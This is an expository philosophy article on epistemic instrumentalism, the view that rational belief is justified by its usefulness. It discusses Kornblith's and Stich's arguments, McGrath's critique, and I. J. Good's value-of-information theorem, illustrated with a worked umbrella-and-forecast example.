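# Instrumentalist justifications of epistemic rationality and the objection from indifferent goals

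## What does it mean to justify rational belief by its usefulness?

Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that people should believe what their evidence supports because doing so serves their goals. W. V. Quine, Richard Foley, Larry Laudan and Hilary Kornblith proposed versions of it in the later twentieth century. Thomas Kelly's 2003 critique has shaped most of the discussion since. Its main objection is that people seem to have reason to believe many truths that none of their goals depend on.

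### Two kinds of rationality

Suppose a detective finds the butler's fingerprints on the murder weapon, learns that a witness saw him leave the library with blood on his cuffs, and concludes that he did it. Her belief is epistemically rational in the sense used by Kelly, a critic of instrumentalism, who defines epistemic rationality, roughly, as believing what one's evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable. Brössel, Eder and Huber (2014) defend a form of instrumentalism in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, but they too equate epistemically rational belief with belief that the evidence supports. The definition does not mention what the detective wants, so if she went on thinking the butler innocent because she liked him, she would be epistemically irrational.

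Suppose a student in a lecture wants to ask a question. She knows that the lecturer calls on people who raise their hands, so she raises hers. This is instrumental rationality, taking the means to one's ends. Her reason to raise her hand comes entirely from what she wants, so she would have no reason to raise it if she had no question to ask.

Instrumentalists think the detective is more like the student than she seems. She wants to find out who committed the murder, or to get the murderer off the streets, and relying on the fingerprints is the way to do it.

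### Norms, reasons and goals

An epistemic norm is a rule about what to believe, such as "believe what your evidence supports". A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something, and an epistemic reason counts in a particular way in favour of believing something. Worsnip illustrates this in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals* with a conversation set in July 2022. You believe that the pandemic will be completely over by the following summer, and a friend asks what reason there is to believe that. If you answer that the thought comforts you, you have misunderstood the question, because your friend was asking for an epistemic reason, of which evidence is the standard example.

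A hypothetical reason depends on the goals of the person who has it, while a categorical reason holds whatever those goals are. Wrenn (2004), in *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity*, makes the same distinction between rules. "Those who wish to lose weight ought to exercise more and eat less" is a hypothetical rule, so it doesn't apply to anyone who is happy with their weight. The rule that one should respect other people's rights might be categorical. If it is, your neighbour's right to her property is enough to oblige you to leave it alone, whether or not you care about being a good neighbour.

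Wrenn adds that one can judge a person by a rule even when the person has no reason to follow it. In blackjack, a player who wants to win as much as possible should double his bet when he holds 11 and the dealer shows a 6. Suppose Jeff doubles in this situation, but he is trying to lose money. He has still made a good bet. The rule applies to him, in the sense that it makes sense to grade his play by it, but it doesn't bind him, because he lacks the goal that would give him a reason to comply. Similarly, someone who calls a belief unjustified may be grading it without claiming that the believer had any reason to do better.

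In *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Côté-Bouchard argues that philosophers have often conflated two questions about epistemic norms. The first is what the norms require. An instrumentalist can answer that being epistemically rational is taking the means to one's epistemic ends, such as believing truths and avoiding errors. The second is why anyone should comply with the norms, whatever they require. An instrumentalist can answer that we have reason to comply because, and insofar as, doing so is a means to our ends.

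One can accept either answer without the other. Someone might think that epistemic rationality consists in pursuing truth efficiently, and that we ought to pursue truth because God commands it. Someone else might think that the norms are plain duties to follow the evidence, which don't mention goals, and that a scientist has reason to observe them because she wants the recognition that good science brings. Christopher Cowie (2014) and Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) use the name "epistemic instrumentalism" only for the answer to the "why comply?" question. This usage is helpful because Côté-Bouchard finds that the best-known arguments on both sides are really about that claim.

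### Whose goals, and which ones?

An instrumentalist has to specify the goals that rational belief serves. In *The Theory of Epistemic Rationality* (1987), Foley specified a single goal, that of now believing truths and now not believing falsehoods. He combined it with a general account of rationality, which Alston (1989) lays out and then criticises in *Foley's Theory of Epistemic Rationality*. On this account, people are rational when they pursue their goals in a way that they would believe to be effective if they reflected carefully. So it is rational for a detective to believe that the butler did it if, on careful reflection, she would think that believing it is an effective way to have true beliefs and avoid false ones. Foley held that she would think so if and only if she has an argument for the butler's guilt that, on reflection, she would think likely to lead from truths to truths,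 and whose premises she would find no good reason to suspect.

Foley's goal has to include both believing truths and avoiding falsehoods, because a person who cared only about the first could believe everything, and one who cared only about the second could believe nothing. The goal also concerns what a person believes now, not what she will believe later. A scientist might talk herself into believing a shaky hypothesis, work harder because of it, and end up discovering a great deal. Her confidence may have been an excellent way to gain true beliefs later, but it wasn't a good way of having true beliefs at the time, so by Foley's standard it was epistemically irrational.

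Alston objects to describing beliefs as means to a goal, because people choose means but mostly don't choose their beliefs. He compares belief with blood pressure, since a certain blood pressure is good for my health but I can't adopt it at will to get healthy. He would rather call beliefs that serve a goal instrumentally valuable, and he thinks Foley could do the same without changing the substance of his theory. This amendment helps instrumentalists generally, because they no longer have to make the odd claim that people choose beliefs the way they choose tools.

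The other main form of instrumentalism, usually represented by Kornblith, starts from whatever goals the agent has, including practical ones. If I want a coffee, it helps to have a true belief about when the café opens, and if I want a long and healthy life, it helps to have true beliefs about what is poisonous. Following the evidence is a good way to get true beliefs, and true beliefs are a good way to get most other things, so on this view a person who cares nothing for truth as such can still have reason to be epistemically rational. The literature, following Matthew Lockard, calls the Foley type "intellectualist" and the Kornblith type "pragmatist". Worsnip lists a further candidate between them, which starts from particular goals of finding something out, such as whether there is intelligent life on other planets.

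Instrumentalists also disagree about whether people always have a reason to follow epistemic norms. Universal instrumentalists think they do, because following the norms always serves some goal of the agent. A more modest instrumentalist can hold that epistemic norms get their force from the agent's goals and accept that the norms sometimes have no force.

### Why philosophers want the view to be true

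Much of the appeal of instrumentalism comes from naturalism, the view that science gives the best account of what knowledge is. In the 1960s, Quine proposed that epistemology should become a branch of psychology that studies how people get from sensory stimulation to a theory of the world. Jaegwon Kim replied that this would abandon epistemology. Psychologists can describe how people arrive at their beliefs, but epistemologists want to know whether those beliefs are justified, which is an evaluative question. Wilfrid Sellars had already made a similar point. He argued that crediting someone with knowledge involves judging their reasons and justifications, which no empirical description does.

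Quine called normative epistemology "a branch of engineering", the "technology of truth-seeking". He noted that mathematics exposes the gambler's fallacy, psychology exposes perceptual illusions and wishful thinking, and physics and neurology give grounds for discounting the testimony of psychics. Each finding yields advice for anyone who wants true beliefs or good predictions. Once the goal is specified, the "ought" becomes a factual claim about what achieves it, which scientists can test.

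Wrenn (2006), in *Epistemology as Engineering?*, compares epistemology to civil engineering. Engineers use physics, geology and economics to work out how strong a bridge in a given place ought to be and which concrete is good for the roadway. These are real evaluations and prescriptions, and nobody finds them mysterious. They are also entirely hypothetical, since a good bridge for pedestrians isn't a good one for lorries.

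Laudan did something similar for the philosophy of science, under the name "normative naturalism". Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, explains that for Laudan, rules of scientific method really have the form "if one's goal is y, then one ought to do x", even when they are stated as "one ought to do x". For example, Karl Popper advised scientists to avoid ad hoc hypotheses (patches that rescue a theory from one awkward result). On Laudan's reading, this means that if you want risky theories, you ought to avoid ad hoc hypotheses. We can then use the historical record to help judge the advice, by checking whether scientists who followed it got the risky theories they wanted.

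Wrenn separates seven versions of the complaint that a scientific epistemology can't be normative, and concludes that the engineering reply alone answers only the four least sophisticated. Engineers can work out the best way to reach a goal, and can rate a goal by its usefulness for some further goal, but their methods are ill-suited to showing that a goal is worth having for its own sake. Advice on getting the most out of heroin, for example, may be as correct as advice on getting the most out of dinner, whether or not the goal is worth having.

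Laudan faced a version of this difficulty. He thought it irrational to keep pursuing an aim one believes is unreachable, and Harvey Siegel objected that observation can show that an aim is unreachable but not that we ought to drop it. Freedman defends Laudan by taking the standard from actual scientific practice, and accepts that the result is a kind of relativism, since scientific practice could change.

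Côté-Bouchard argues that a critic of naturalism can grant that epistemic rationality is means-end rationality and still ask whether the "ought" in "you ought to take the means to your ends" is a natural fact. If it isn't, the naturalist faces the same problem about means-end rationality. She needs the further claim that having a goal is enough to create a genuine reason, which philosophers dispute outside epistemology too.

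In *Epistemic instrumentalism, permissibility, and reasons for belief*, Steglich-Petersen thinks that the most plausible instrumentalism may fit naturalism no better than its rival, but he likes it because it gives one theory of what people ought to do and believe instead of two. It also explains why anyone should care about epistemic norms, which is hard to see if those norms have no connection to anything else we care about. His example is a chemical kit for repairing a lawn. Before spraying it, you may well have a categorical reason to find out whether it harms the environment. That gives you a reason to take the means to finding out, so you ought to look for evidence and believe accordingly. The step from aim to means is instrumental, but you may not be free to give up the aim.

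### What else depends on the answer

On the pragmatist form of instrumentalism, a person can in principle weigh evidence against practical needs in deciding what to believe. Worsnip describes someone who gets good evidence that he may soon lose his job. Believing it would prompt him to look for other work, which would help him, but it would also set off his anxiety disorder. For the pragmatist, the evidence and the practical effects give him reasons of the same kind, since they all come from his goals. This will appeal to anyone who thinks there must be an answer to what he should believe, all things considered. Worsnip counts it as a defect, because there seems to be a sense of "ought" in which the evidence settles the matter and the anxiety is irrelevant, and he doubts that the pragmatist can recover that sense. If epistemic norms form a domain of their own, that sense is preserved, but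 it is harder to explain how epistemic and practical reasons could be compared.

The debate also bears on moral reasons. Some moral sceptics, most famously J. L. Mackie, argue that categorical reasons have no place in a scientific picture of the world. Defenders of morality often reply that we also seem to have categorical reasons to believe what the evidence supports. If being categorical discredited a reason, it would discredit these epistemic reasons too, and few sceptics want to give up reasons for belief. An instrumentalist can reject the comparison, because she holds that epistemic reasons are hypothetical.

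### The rival view

The opposing position is intrinsicalism, the view that epistemic norms bind in their own right, whatever anyone's goals are. Steglich-Petersen, who takes the name from Cowie, counts T. M. Scanlon, Derek Parfit, Ralph Wedgwood and Kelly among its supporters. A popular version starts from the claim that beliefs are by nature correct only if they are true, and derives norms about evidence from that standard. Intrinsicalists can accept that the detective's belief is useful to her, but they claim that the fingerprints would give her a reason to believe the butler guilty even if the belief were not useful.

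People easily confuse the claim that facts about what we have reason to believe don't depend on our goals with the claim that true beliefs are valuable in themselves. Wrenn's term "categoricalism" covers anyone who thinks either that justified belief is intrinsically valuable or that the rules of justification are categorical. Worsnip separates the two claims. He accepts the first but takes no position on whether having a true belief is good. Some reasons may not come from something's being valuable.

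Côté-Bouchard sets out at length Cowie's objection to intrinsicalism. Everyone agrees that believing in line with the evidence is enormously useful. Intrinsicalists add that there is a basic reason to do it, apart from its usefulness. Cowie finds it a striking coincidence that the one way of forming beliefs with this special authority is also the one that helps people get what they want, and he thinks intrinsicalists owe an explanation. Instrumentalists have no coincidence to explain, provided that evidence-based belief is as useful as they suppose.

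## Do true beliefs serve any goal an agent might have?

Universal instrumentalists need every agent to have some goal that following the evidence serves. Kornblith argued in 1993 that any goal will do, because people need true beliefs to work out how to get whatever they want. He was partly replying to Stephen Stich, who thinks that most of us, on reflection, wouldn't care whether our beliefs are true.

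### Stich's genie

Stich came to the subject through experiments by psychologists such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which seemed to show that bright people often reason badly. Anyone who wants to help them has to know what makes one way of reasoning better than another. The usual answers are that better reasoning leads to more justified beliefs, or to more true ones. Stich (1990) rejects both answers in *The Fragmentation of Reason*.

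In his 1991 summary of *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich imagines a powerful genie who offers to change the way we form beliefs. One change would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich thinks most of us wouldn't find this offer especially tempting once we saw what it amounted to.

Stich treats a belief as a brain state that is true if it corresponds to a state of affairs that obtains. Which state of affairs that is depends partly on the causal chains that connect the concepts in the belief to things in the world. If you believe that Thales drank water, one part of your belief corresponds to Thales and another to H2O. But someone could pair beliefs with the world differently, matching the second part to "H2O or XYZ", where XYZ is an imaginary liquid that fills the lakes and falls as rain on another planet. Your belief would then be what Stich calls TRUE* if Thales drank either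 liquid.

Beliefs can be paired with the world in a great many ways, and Stich thinks we use ours largely because of cultural and historical accident. He concludes that most of us won't find having true beliefs desirable in itself. He also thinks some alternatives to truth must be more useful, so we would be better off with slightly more beliefs that are right by one of those standards and slightly fewer true ones.

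Stich proposes instead to judge a person's way of thinking by how likely it is to lead to whatever that person values for its own sake. His main examples are health, happiness and the well-being of one's children. To compare two ways of thinking, you take each one, multiply the probability of each possible result of adopting it by the value the person puts on that result, and add up the products. The one with the higher total is better for that person. Since people value different things, the same way of thinking can be good for one person and bad for another.

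### Three ways to connect norms to desires

Quine's comparison with engineering assumes that truth is the goal. Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, asks why it should be, when other naturalists have suggested biological fitness or, in Stich's case, everything people value apart from truth.

He agrees with Stich that the meaning of the word "justified" can't settle this. Alvin Goldman had argued that we call a belief justified, roughly, when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, and that calling it justified is a way of approving of it. But another culture might have words of approval for beliefs formed in some quite different way. Knowing what our word means wouldn't tell us which culture's standards to adopt.

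Kornblith thinks that if you tell me one of my beliefs is unjustified, you give me a reason to give it up. An account of epistemic norms therefore has to explain why I should care whether my beliefs are justified. He looks for the explanation in people's desires, because wanting something gives me a reason to care about it, and he considers three ways to develop this idea.

One option is that epistemic norms apply only to people who have a certain goal, such as having true beliefs. Kornblith finds this fairly plausible, since many people do have that goal. He also thinks it leaves room for argument about which goal is the right one. Epistemologists disagree about whether good thinking aims at truth alone or also at speed and comprehensiveness, and they don't seem to be merely announcing preferences. They might be trying to work out the point of some activity they all value, such as science.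 But on this view, anyone who doesn't value science can ignore the resulting norms.

Another approach is to find a particular goal that every human being shares. Kornblith doubts that there is one, because "some of us are quite strange". A referee suggested that everyone wants technology and control over nature, and Kornblith replied that some people sincerely want neither.

He prefers to say that epistemic norms apply to anyone who has any goals at all. The norms would still be hypothetical, but they would apply to everyone, because everyone wants something.

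### The toaster

Kornblith's first complaint is that Stich's standard isn't epistemic. If I could secure world peace by believing something against the evidence, I would have good reason to do it, but my belief would still be epistemically bad. Stich can't accept this, since he counts every good effect of a belief in its favour. In *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, McGrath suspects that Stich would happily agree that his standard isn't epistemic, and would claim that it is better than any epistemic standard. Kornblith therefore needs to show that Stich's standard fails on its own terms.

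Suppose you are choosing between two toasters. You work out the consequences of buying each one, assign them values and add up the values. You rely on your own mind at every step, and the result is useful only if you are right about the consequences, about what you value and about the arithmetic.

Suppose that you care only about happiness and have taken Stich's advice to adopt a way of thinking that is good at producing it. Kornblith assumes that most of the beliefs you form this way will be false, because otherwise Stich's standard would recommend much the same thinking as the ordinary standard does. When you ask yourself which toaster will make you happier, you come to believe whatever it would make you happiest to believe. You form beliefs about your own values and your arithmetic in the same way. So you have no reliable way to pick the toaster that will actually make you happier.

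In a note, Kornblith adds that you couldn't correct the mistake later. To decide whether to go back to your old way of thinking, you would have to compare it with the new one, using a mind that no longer tracks the truth.

He concludes that anyone who wants her actions to further what she cares about has a practical reason to favour a way of thinking that produces true beliefs, whether or not she otherwise cares about truth. We rely on our beliefs to weigh all our other concerns, so we should mostly keep those concerns out of the standards we use to judge how we form beliefs.

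Kornblith allows that things other than truth can matter, such as speed. A perfectly accurate way of thinking would be of little value if it took too long to reach an answer. He would welcome an argument that everyone ought to value truth for its own sake, but he didn't see how to give one.

Robert Nozick also treated truth as a means to other things. According to the University of Vermont's *Summary of Chapter 3 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*, he suggested that natural selection favoured humans who could form true beliefs, though approximately true ones were good enough. He also thought that many truths aren't worth knowing, and that believing the truth can get in the way of more important goals, as it might for a murderer's mother. True belief would then be useful for a great many purposes, but not for all.

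### Accurate only where it matters

Selim Berker, in a Harvard University handout, *The Value of True Belief* (2011), finds the toaster argument baffling. He argues that if happiness is all that matters, a way of thinking that is good at producing happiness by definition gives you the beliefs that make you happiest. A belief's effect on which toaster you buy already counts toward that happiness. So you will form either the true belief about the toasters or a different one that makes you happier overall.

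Suppose the better toaster would bring you ten units of happiness and the worse one six, and believing that the worse one is better would bring you one more unit, because your brother makes it. Acting on the false belief gives you seven units, and acting on the true one gives you ten. Stich's standard favours the true belief here, because it counts everything that follows from a belief, including the purchase. The person in Kornblith's story has beliefs that are pleasant to hold, but that doesn't mean they make her happy.

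But suppose that, once you have the better toaster at home, you would get an extra unit from believing it was the best in town, and that nothing you do will ever depend on that belief. Then you do best to be accurate in the shop and careless afterwards, which gives you eleven units.

Kornblith claims that the rival way of thinking yields mostly false beliefs. McGrath calls this the "divergence assumption" and says that someone who holds Stich's view shouldn't grant it. False beliefs about the speed of an oncoming car or the location of a steep drop are unlikely to help anyone. But people might do well by agreeing with their cultural leaders about politics or religion, whether or not the leaders are right. So the best way of thinking, by Stich's standard, might be accurate about cars and toasters but inaccurate about politics and religion.

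Some evidence suggests that people already think this way. Berker mentions findings that most of us believe we are better drivers, healthier and better looking than average, and less obnoxious than average when using a mobile phone. One plausible explanation is that these beliefs are useful to us, though the fact that they are common doesn't show this. Simion, in *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, thinks such cases are exceptions and that people are mostly reliable. She adds that whether truth best serves our desires is an empirical question, and that Kornblith answered it without empirical evidence, although he thinks philosophy should be continuous with science.

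Even where choices do depend on a belief, an accurate belief may not be the most useful one. Berker notes that an animal might benefit from often believing wrongly that a rustle in the undergrowth is a predator, since running unnecessarily does it little harm, while failing to run from a real predator could kill it. Kornblith can partly answer this, because he allows that the beliefs we need may be accurate probabilities. An animal that correctly thought there was a one in twenty chance of a predator, and knew what was at stake, would run anyway. But it might lack the time or intelligence to calculate this, and then the crude false belief would serve it better.

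McGrath suggests that Kornblith could borrow a reply from rule utilitarians, who judge actions by whether they follow the most beneficial rules. People can't use the rule "always do whatever is best", so it isn't a real option, even though it seems better than any other rule. "Believe the truth except where a falsehood would serve you better" may be unusable in the same way. If people can't be accurate about some subjects and careless about others without the carelessness spreading, they may do best to aim at truth on every subject, and some philosophers defend accuracy as a general policy for this reason. McGrath thinks psychologists would have to find out which ways of forming beliefs people can use.

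There is another reason to doubt that anyone could deliberately follow the selective approach. To know that a false belief is harmless, you need accurate beliefs about which of your future choices depend on it. In the toaster case, you would have to be right that you won't buy another toaster or advise a friend on one. But this doesn't rule out biases that nobody chose. Natural selection could have left us with false beliefs that are useful on average, even if nobody worked out that they are.

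Kornblith's argument gives every agent who chooses by weighing costs and benefits a reason to want accurate beliefs about whatever her choices depend on, but not about everything. Berker imagines someone whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in Harvard Yard, and can't see how a true belief about the continuum hypothesis (a claim in mathematics about the sizes of infinite sets) would help this person do that.

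### Stich's case against truth

The toaster argument also leaves much of Stich's case unanswered. Stich compared truth with closely similar properties, such as being TRUE*, whereas Kornblith compared it with being pleasant. If there is no XYZ in our shops or kitchens, a shopper whose beliefs are mostly TRUE* will choose as good a toaster as one whose beliefs are mostly true. Kornblith says in a note that he can't do justice to this part of Stich's argument. Berker makes the related point that Kornblith would need to show that truth is a better goal than knowledge, or than beliefs that merely fit what we observe.

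This may not matter much to an instrumentalist. If truth and its close relatives never differ in a way that could affect a choice, people will need to follow the evidence whichever of them they want. It matters more if, as Stich thinks, some alternatives are more useful than truth.

Miščević (1991) gives a shorter argument against Stich. If the judgement that truth is worthless is true, and its being true has good consequences, then truth has worth in at least this one case, so the judgement is false. But Stich can accept that some truths are useful, since he claims that truth is less useful than some of its rivals.

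In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, published before Kornblith's paper, Stich (1991) answers a more worrying objection. Goldman and Gilbert Harman had suggested that his reasoning would also show that we shouldn't care whether our desires come true. Stich admits this worried him for a long time. He replies that the matching offer from the genie would be to change our desires so that the world as it is satisfies more of them. He compares this to Stoicism, which he says doesn't tempt most of us.

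The reply seems to address only part of the difficulty. Stich wants us to judge ways of thinking by whether they bring about what we value. But what counts as getting what you value depends on how your desires correspond to states of affairs. If the way beliefs correspond to the world is too arbitrary to care about, it is hard to see why the same isn't true of the way desires correspond to it.

Michael Bishop argued that a version of "strategic reliabilism" is better than Stich's pragmatism by pragmatic standards. *Strategic Reliabilism* (Bishop and Trout 2008) describes strategic reliabilism as the view that excellent reasoning is efficient reasoning that leads reliably to significant true beliefs. The view takes speed into account, as Kornblith allowed, and restricts the goal to truths that matter. Stich replied that he was not convinced, so as of 2009 he still had not accepted truth as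 the goal.

### Do all desires give reasons?

Kornblith assumes that wanting something gives a person a reason to pursue it, which many philosophers dispute. McGrath mentions Warren Quinn's example of a man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees. It seems odd to say that the urge gives him a reason to turn one on. McGrath thinks Kornblith could start instead from the aims people have reason to have, since true beliefs would help them achieve those too.

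Simion worries that if a norm depends on a desire, it is only as strong as the desire is good. True beliefs help a binge smoker get cigarettes, but if he shouldn't want cigarettes, it isn't clear that he has much reason to want the beliefs. She would like an account on which epistemic norms have more weight than norms that depend on desires.

She also applies Linda Zagzebski's example of coffee machines. Once you have a good cup of coffee, it is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Similarly, once you have what you wanted, it doesn't seem to matter that true beliefs helped you get it. Kornblith can reply that people also judge their ways of thinking before they get what they want. Someone who hasn't yet had her coffee has good reason to choose the reliable machine.

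### From the general to the particular

McGrath's main criticism is that Kornblith conflates the question of why we should care about having beliefs that satisfy epistemic norms with the question of how a piece of evidence gives someone a reason to believe a particular thing.

McGrath thinks Kornblith makes real progress in explaining why we should care. He compares the problem with that of Glaucon, who asks in Plato's *Republic* why anyone should be moral. You might persuade Glaucon that moral people enjoy a satisfaction that others rarely have and don't have to exhaust themselves keeping up a pretence. Glaucon could accept all this and still think he has more reason to be amoral. In the same way, Kornblith shows that we have some reason to want beliefs that meet a standard of truth, but not that we have more reason to want these than whichever beliefs serve us best.

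In later work (2021), Kornblith says that nature sets the standard for knowledge, since an animal's ways of forming beliefs must be reliable enough for its species to survive. McGrath replies that we can still ask why we should care about meeting nature's standard.

He is less impressed by what Kornblith's argument implies about particular beliefs. Perhaps my reason to follow the evidence in general gives me a reason to believe each thing my evidence supports. Similarly, McGrath has good reason to be a person who wears a seatbelt whenever his car is moving, so he has some reason to wear one even when he is only moving the car from his driveway to the quiet street outside.

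But the reason to wear a seatbelt in the driveway is weak, and a little discomfort might outweigh it, whereas evidence that rules something out gives a very strong reason not to believe it. McGrath also thinks that the two reasons differ in kind. Suppose he believes his cat is outside, until his wife remarks how cute it looks asleep on the bookshelf, and he turns and sees it. If asked why he changed his mind, he would mention his wife's remark and what he saw. It would be odd for him to mention the general benefits of having true beliefs. His reason is more like the reason to wear a seatbelt on the busy road from Philadelphia to New York, which comes from the danger of that drive and not from the value of a habit.

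An instrumentalist could start from the goal of having a true belief about one particular question, without appealing to general policies, as Steglich-Petersen and Skipper did in 2020. On their view, better evidence gives you a stronger reason to believe what it supports, because that belief is more likely to achieve the goal. McGrath objects that wanting the truth more would also give you a stronger reason. Someone with weak evidence who desperately wants to know could then have as strong a reason to believe as someone with excellent evidence who hardly cares, which seems wrong.

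Another possibility, which Luis Oliveira suggested to McGrath, is that whatever grounds the general reason might also ground each particular reason directly. In Kornblith's account, that would be the satisfaction of the person's goals. McGrath answers that not believing a certain truth might best serve a person's goals. If she is considering the question, and has strong evidence whose force she can see, she still seems to have a strong reason to believe that truth.

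## When does a more accurate belief make no difference to a decision?

Kornblith's argument gives people a reason to want accurate beliefs about whatever their choices depend on. Decision theorists can say exactly when a choice depends on a belief, and how much a person can expect to gain from a more accurate one. The central result is the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it only if some possible finding would change the choice.

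Good was answering a puzzle that A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier, which Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. You can work out the probability that Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given everything you know about the race. Ayer was criticising the view that probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view both figures are correct, so it is hard to explain why everyone would rather bet using the one based on more evidence.

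Good argued that people can expect to make better decisions by using their evidence. He treated reviewing what they already know as another observation, so his proof covers both the evidence they have and the evidence they could get. His theorem therefore justifies the epistemic norm "take account of all your evidence" by showing that following it is useful.

Frank Ramsey had proved a version in the 1920s, but his *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* came out only in 1990, sixty years after his death. In 1931, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets.

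### An umbrella and a forecast

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 and you are deciding whether to take an umbrella. Utility is a number for how much you value an outcome. With the umbrella, your utility is 8 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry. Without it, your utility is 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry.

If you have to choose now, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.6. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so you leave it at home.

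Suppose you can see a forecast that is always right before you decide. You will take the umbrella only if it is going to rain, so your expected payoff is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4. The value of information is how much you expect learning something to improve the result of a decision, which here is 2.4.

A forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather, is worth less than a perfect one. If the chance of rain is 0.3, the chance of a rain forecast is 0.38, which is the sum of a 0.24 chance that rain is forecast and comes and a 0.14 chance that rain is forecast but the day stays dry. Each figure in the table is the probability of the forecast multiplied by the utility you could then expect from your choice.

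| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2.76 | 3.84 | 6.60 |
| Leave it at home | 1.40 | 5.60 | 7.00 |
| Make the better choice after each forecast | 2.76 | 5.60 | 8.36 |

The best choice is to take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain and leave it otherwise, which gives you 8.36. This imperfect forecast is worth 1.36.

### The theorem and its proof

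Write $P(h)$ for the probability of a possibility $h$, such as rain, and $u(a,h)$ for the utility of choosing option $a$ when $h$ is the case. Someone who chooses now can expect

$$U_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_h P(h)\,u(a,h),$$

where "$\max_a$" means that she takes the option with the highest total. Someone who will first see one of several possible results $e$, and then choose, can expect

$$U_{\text{look}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid e)\,u(a,h),$$

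where $P(h \mid e)$ is the probability of $h$ given that result. Good proved that $U_{\text{look}}$ is never less than $U_{\text{now}}$.

The proof uses the fact that $P(e)$ times $P(h \mid e)$ is $P(h,e)$, the probability that $h$ and $e$ both occur. With this substitution, the theorem becomes

$$\sum_e \max_a \sum_h P(h,e)\,u(a,h) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e \sum_h P(h,e)\,u(a,h).$$

The two sides differ only in the order of adding and choosing. The right-hand side adds up each row of the table and takes the larger total, 7. The left-hand side takes the larger figure in each column and then adds them, which gives 8.36. Choosing the largest figure in each column can't give a smaller total than choosing one row for all columns. This row-and-column presentation comes from *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013).

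In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the situation to a government that can choose a different tax regime for each state. It can't do worse than with a single national regime, because it could choose the same one everywhere. It does better only if different regimes suit different states.

Similarly, evidence is worth nothing to a decision if the same option is best whatever the result. Suppose that before deciding about the umbrella you could learn whether a long-dead philosopher was left-handed. The chance of rain is 0.3 whichever hand he wrote with, so you would leave the umbrella at home and expect 7 either way, and the value of learning his handedness is exactly 0.

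Even evidence that bears on the question can be worth nothing. In the umbrella case, you do better to take the umbrella only if the chance of rain is above one in three. A forecast that is right 53% of the time raises the chance of rain from 0.3 to about 0.326 if it predicts rain, and lowers it to about 0.275 if it predicts a dry day. Your belief will be slightly better informed, but you will leave the umbrella at home either way, so the forecast is also worth 0.

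In the umbrella example, a graph of your expected utility against your credence in rain falls in a straight line from 10 to about 6.7, at a credence of one in three, and then rises in a straight line to 8. Evidence will raise or lower your credence, but the average of the credences you might end up with is the one you started with. So evidence gains you nothing on average unless those possible credences lie on both sides of the bend.

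Ramsey considered choices that can vary by small amounts, such as how much grain to order. In such a choice, each change in credence can slightly change the best amount. Ramsey concluded that evidence is then worth something unless it is irrelevant, meaning that it would not shift your credence. So whether a slight improvement in accuracy has any value depends on the options a person has.

### When free evidence does harm

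Good's proof depends on several assumptions, the most obvious being that the evidence is free. Ahmed and Salow stress that "free" means taking no time and forgoing no opportunities, as well as requiring no money, so the theorem doesn't imply that you should read everything on a subject before writing about it. Evidence that can't change your choice isn't worth even a little time or money. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) proves the same point for biologists deciding whether further measurements are worth making.

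Getting the evidence must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the match is needed, he tells Abbott he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check, but lighting it has used it up.

The theorem fails for a similar reason when knowing something changes how much you enjoy it. Suppose you are going to watch a detective film tonight, and your utility will be 10 if you don't know who the murderer is and 4 if you do. You will watch the film either way, so according to the formula, learning the murderer's name now is worth 0. In fact, it would lower your utility by 6. The formula uses the same $u(a,h)$ for watching the film whether or not you know the ending, but here the two utilities differ. One could reply that the information isn't free if it spoils the film. But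 this protects the theorem only by excluding such cases, and it gives you no reason to want to know the ending.

Good also assumes that your choice is not evidence about the state of the world. Skyrms shows why this matters with a version of Newcomb's problem. An experimenter has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. She is usually right. Evidential decision theorists, who judge a choice by how good an outcome it indicates, recommend taking only the closed box. But if she let you look inside the closed box first for free, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, which is evidence that the closed box is empty. An evidential decision theorist would therefore refuse to look.

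The proof assumes that people are confident they will handle the evidence well. In the standard theory, this means that after learning $e$, they set their credence in each claim to their earlier credence in it given $e$ (conditionalization), then choose the best option by their new credences. Skyrms's counterexamples are a prisoner who expects a mindworm to make him believe the opposite of whatever he learns, and a compulsive loser who understands the evidence and then picks the worst option. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that ordinary people also have good reasons to be unsure how they will update, and that rationality can then require them to turn down free, relevant evidence.

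Ahmed and Salow give a stranger case, in which people may not know what evidence they have. You are about to glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of sixty positions. You can see only well enough to narrow these down to three, the true position and its neighbours. You can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even, each for 60 cents, and a winning bet pays a dollar. Neither is worth buying before you look. If the hand is at 53, your evidence leaves open 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. You would lose in the same way at every other position, so you know in advance that looking will cost you 60 cents.

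Ahmed and Salow suppose that you can't tell exactly which three positions your evidence leaves open. If you could, you would know that the hand was at the middle one. They admit that some philosophers reject this description of your evidence, but they think a theorem that depends on how this dispute is settled is less obvious than it looks.

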